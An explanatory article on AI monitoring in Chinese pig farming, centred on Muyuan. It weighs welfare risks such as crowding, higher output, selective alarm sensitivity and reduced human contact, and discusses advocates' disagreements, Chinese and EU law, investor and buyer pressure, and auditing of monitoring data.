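Without monitoring, disease makes a pen of 36 pigs less profitable than a pen of 30. Monitoring saves the most money where disease is worst, so the most crowded pen becomes the most profitable. The pigs in it are healthier than 36 unmonitored pigs would have been, but they have less room than the 30 they replaced. But if monitoring raised earnings in the crowded pen only to 170 yuan per pig, the farm would earn more by staying at 30.

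Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, expect monitoring to benefit farms with the worst housing most. Workers have to climb stacked chicken cages to find sick birds, for example, so cameras save more labour there than in an open barn. Such farms could then take a larger share of the market, and the average animal would be worse off even if conditions improved on every existing farm.

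There is some indirect evidence that monitoring leads farms to crowd their animals. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites studies in which larger herds were more likely to have the technology, and others in which deaths and infectious disease generally rose with herd size. But a large herd isn't necessarily a crowded one, and large farms may just find it easier to afford sensors. No study it cites shows a farm reducing floor space because it had installed monitoring.

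In China, swine fever and scarce land had already led producers to move pigs into sealed multi-storey buildings, so monitoring is at most one cause of intensive farming there. The best answer to the objection that monitoring enables crowding is a legal minimum for space per pig, which would let farms keep the health benefits of monitoring but stop them from packing in more pigs. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose a rule that advances in AI must never justify higher stocking limits, though this can work only where a limit already exists.

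### Cheaper pork and more pigs

Even if monitoring improved each pig's life, it could lead farms to raise more pigs. *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the effect on each animal highly uncertain but expresses fair confidence that more animals will live on factory farms. Farms buy the technology to cut costs, and lower costs make it profitable to produce more. The post says that earlier critics missed this point, but Tuyttens and colleagues include it as the last of their twelve threats, warning that cheaper animal products will increase consumption.

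By making pork cheaper, monitoring could plausibly lead farms to slaughter more pigs, but the effect could be small. Suppose that pork became 1 percent cheaper throughout China and people bought 0.5 percent more. Farms would slaughter about 3.6 million more pigs a year, on top of 720 million. But if the saving came from cutting deaths in the finishing pens from 4 to 3 percent, farms would need to put only 746 million pigs in those pens instead of 750 million, so fewer pigs would be born even though more were slaughtered. Savings on feed or labour would not reduce births in this way.

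*AI can help animal advocacy more than it can help industrial*, another forum post, argues that AI will bring intensive farms only marginal gains because space, feed and energy limit what they can do. Both posts make predictions, and testing them well would require comparing production costs and pig numbers before and after farms adopted the technology.

### What farms buy

Critics also argue that software is designed to do whatever its owner pays for. Their evidence comes mostly from dairy farms. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a survey of Italian farms in which 48.6 percent automatically detected when cows were ready for insemination, but only 0.2 percent automatically monitored lameness. By another count, companies had brought to market at least 11 motion-sensor products for timing insemination, and two for detecting lameness.

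*A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) found that poultry research had focused more on health and welfare than on production, so researchers' priorities don't explain the gap. The difficulty comes later, when a company has to find farmers who will pay for the technology. *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) warns that if the technology keeps concentrating on health and productivity, these may come to define welfare.

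An owner can also choose which illnesses to prioritize. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out that a company could make its alarms very sensitive to a costly epidemic and much less sensitive to a painful condition that costs the company little if ignored. If a farm's system detected 95 percent of contagious fevers but only 30 percent of lameness cases, the farm could still truthfully advertise that it monitors for both.

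They propose that companies should publish what their systems detect and what staff do about it, and that no company should be allowed to lower sensitivity to avoid false alarms. The first proposal is better than the second. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a study in which dairy farmers checked the cow after only 21 percent of disease alerts, and were more likely to believe an alert if they received fewer than 20 a day. A farm that reduces alarms may therefore help more animals. Publishing the sensitivity for each condition would let outsiders judge whether the farm had a good reason for doing so.

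The best reply to the objection is that someone else can pay. Dawkins, in *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, writes that if welfare technology doesn't pay for itself, farmers will need another business model. McDonald's and an American research foundation have put 4 million dollars into tools that monitor chickens' walking, calls and behaviour, and Dawkins's own project received 271,865 dollars of their latest funding. Large buyers can get developers to measure things that farmers wouldn't pay for. It is less clear that the birds benefit. Dawkins (2025), in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still lists scientific evidence of better welfare on commercial farms as a condition the technology must meet.

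### Time with the animals

Tuyttens and colleagues also worry that animals may learn to fear people. Machines tend to take over feeding and observation, which animals don't mind or even like, leaving people to vaccinate, castrate and move them. Workers may also lose the skill of recognising a sick animal, which matters most when the equipment fails. A Danish study identified technical breakdowns as a risk factor for neglect on pig and cattle farms.

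There is fairly good evidence that contact with animals changes people's attitudes toward them. In one experiment, animal science and veterinary students thought more highly of chickens' intelligence and feelings after spending two hours training individual birds. But these were students in a class, and the claim that sensors make farm workers care less is still a prediction.

Workers who no longer have to count pigs could spend that time on the ones that need help, but Tuyttens and colleagues think competition is more likely to lead farms to keep more animals per worker. Muyuan's rising sales per employee are consistent with this, but they don't show how workers spend their time with the pigs. Where swine fever is a threat, fewer visits by workers also protect the pigs from infection.

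Part of this disagreement is about ethics. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would not object to a machine that relieves pain as well as a person would. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch lean towards care ethics, which values the relationship itself. But they accept AI monitoring in an imaginary sanctuary that exists only for the animals, as long as it supports human care rather than replacing it. So they mainly object to using AI for profit without ethical limits.

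### The split among advocates

Jeff Sebo, a professor of environmental studies at New York University, told Payne that pain detection could help producers "humanewash" factory farming, meaning they would market it as kind without changing it. Leonie Bossert, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, and a co-author argue that people don't need an algorithm to know that disease, poor housing and painful procedures hurt animals, and they would spend the money on prevention instead.

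This argument is convincing for castration or a bare floor, where the farm only has to apply a known remedy. It is less convincing for infections, because even a farm with straw and plenty of space will have some sick pigs, and someone has to find them. Suresh Raja, who founded a company that develops pain detection, agrees with Bossert that the technology should support people's decisions, not replace them.

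Advocates disagree most sharply over whether to help build such systems. *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026) criticises the groups that do. The nonprofit Frontier Husbandry is hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm, with donors covering the cost of failed experiments. Aaron Boddy, who co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project, has said it "just seems unavoidable" that AI will make farming more intensive. He hopes advocates can still steer the technology towards better monitoring of each animal.

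Collectively Gary rejects the word "unavoidable" and proposes a "durability test", in which advocates ask whether a project makes the industry last longer, regardless of whether it reduces suffering inside it. HERBIVORE CLUB similarly warns in the title of its Muyuan story that AI could make animal exploitation harder to end. One campaigner's main political demand is a ban on AI on factory farms, according to Plant Based News' *AI Caught In 'Tug-Of-War' Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy*.

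Early treatment of pneumonia fails the durability test because it makes the farm more profitable. Refusing to support it for that reason would leave pigs sick now for the sake of a future without pig farms that may never come. Advocates who work with producers, however, may strengthen an industry that a campaign could have shrunk, and neither side can prove its forecast.

Advocates also have less influence over Muyuan than over a small company that depends on charitable money. Muyuan develops its own robots and has strong financial reasons to continue whether or not advocates approve. Advocates are more likely to influence what Muyuan measures and publishes than to persuade it to stop using the robots.

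### Chinese law and voluntary standards

China still has no national animal welfare law. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Animal Husbandry* (2022) requires governments to encourage large-scale, standardised and "intelligent" farming, which favours companies like Muyuan. It also requires farms to give animals suitable living conditions, but doesn't specify how much space a pig needs or whether a sow must have room to turn round.

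China's legislature approved a revised Agriculture Law on 28 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. China Daily's *China approves law to enhance food security and modernize farming* (2026) lists the law's main aims as food security, higher incomes for farmers and modernisation. These aims give farms another reason to automate, but they don't require farms to measure animal welfare.

Voluntary standards go further. Beijing Youth Daily's *2026动物福利与可持续农食大会启幕* (2026) reports that the organisers of an animal welfare conference in Beijing on 15 October published welfare standards for dairy cows, donkeys and large yellow croaker, a farmed fish. They also issued certificates and a list of recommended products for buyers. A voluntary welfare standard for pigs has existed since 2014. Participants also discussed a draft guide for rating livestock companies on environmental, social and governance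 matters. If the final version includes floor space and sow housing, investors could use it to compare Muyuan with its rivals.

The public might accept stricter rules. In a Faunalytics survey, 52 percent of Chinese consumers said they would support a law requiring more humane treatment of farmed animals, but the survey doesn't show how much more they would pay for pork.

### Investors, buyers and foreign rules

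Since listing its shares in Hong Kong in February 2026, Muyuan has had to follow that exchange's rules as well as the mainland's. Hong Kong requires an annual report on environmental and social matters such as emissions, working conditions and product safety. Animal welfare isn't a required topic, so investors who want Muyuan to cover it would have to ask.

Lenders seem to have had limited influence so far. Faunalytics summarises a study of 37 large Chinese food companies, which scored their 2019 reports from 0 for no mention of animal welfare to 4 for a detailed and open account. No company scored above 2. Company size and board make-up affected the scores, but profits and debts did not, so borrowing doesn't appear to make a company more open about animal welfare. A lender could still make such reporting a condition of a loan.

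Buyers can be more effective. Constance Li gives the example of Red Tractor, a British quality mark that covers 95 percent of the country's milk. In 2021 it banned farms from routinely killing male dairy calves. An investor told Li that sales of semen sorted to produce female calves then rose steeply. The technology had existed since the 1990s, but the new rule gave farmers a reason to buy it. Li also reports that Walmart requires its fresh pork suppliers to have video monitoring on sow farms and to accept unannounced video audits by an independent body. A Chinese supermarket or restaurant chain could ask Muyuan for the same.

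European Union rules on pigs are much more specific than China's. Besides setting minimum floor areas, they require farms to keep sows in groups from four weeks after insemination until a week before farrowing, which is about 79 of the 114 days of pregnancy. Pigs must always have material to investigate, such as straw, and farms may not dock tails routinely. These rules are not fully enforced, since most pigs in the EU still have docked tails. The Pig Site's *EU adopts first-ever livestock strategy to boost sector resilience* (2026) reports that a new EU strategy covers animal welfare alongside competitiveness, but unlike a law, the strategy doesn't bind farms.

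The European Commission has also proposed welfare indicators, which *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming* compares with existing technology. They include deaths, illness, antimicrobial use, lameness, injuries, abnormal behaviour, stocking density and contact with people. Muyuan could report several of these from data it probably already has. Europe is more useful as a model for Muyuan than as a source of pressure, because EU housing rules don't apply to pigs raised elsewhere and Muyuan plans to expand in Southeast Asia.

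The EU's AI Act would add little protection for the pigs because it classifies systems by the danger they pose to people's health, safety and rights. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers but not monitoring pigs, so a camera in a pig house could face stricter rules if it were used to evaluate staff.

### What Muyuan publishes and who sees the data

Muyuan publishes its production costs, the change in its antibiotic use and general statements about welfare. It doesn't publish how many alarms the robots raise, how many are correct or how soon someone checks the pig. Without those figures, an investor can't tell whether the system works or is expensive equipment that staff ignore.

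| Who | Known access to the monitoring data |
|---|---|
| Muyuan's farm staff and vets | Alerts and records |
| Alibaba Cloud | Hosts the data platform, but its right to use the data is unclear |
| Government inspectors | No known routine access |
| Investors, buyers and the public | Only what Muyuan chooses to publish |

Secrecy is common in the industry. Li cites a poll of farmers in the American Midwest in which data privacy was the second-biggest concern about monitoring, after cost. Start-ups respond by promising that nobody will see the data without the farmer's permission. This protects farmers from competitors but prevents the outside checks that supporters of monitoring count among its benefits. *Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (2026) recommends that policymakers provide better guidance on sharing data.

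Publishing the number of alarms would help, but it could also backfire, because a company that looks bad when it finds sick pigs has a reason to find fewer. An independent auditor could guard against this by choosing pens and times at random and watching the video. If the auditor watched 300 random clips and found no untreated injury, the true share of clips with a visible one would probably be below about 1 percent:

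upper limit (95 percent confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of clips

An auditor could watch 300 one-minute clips in five hours without entering the building.
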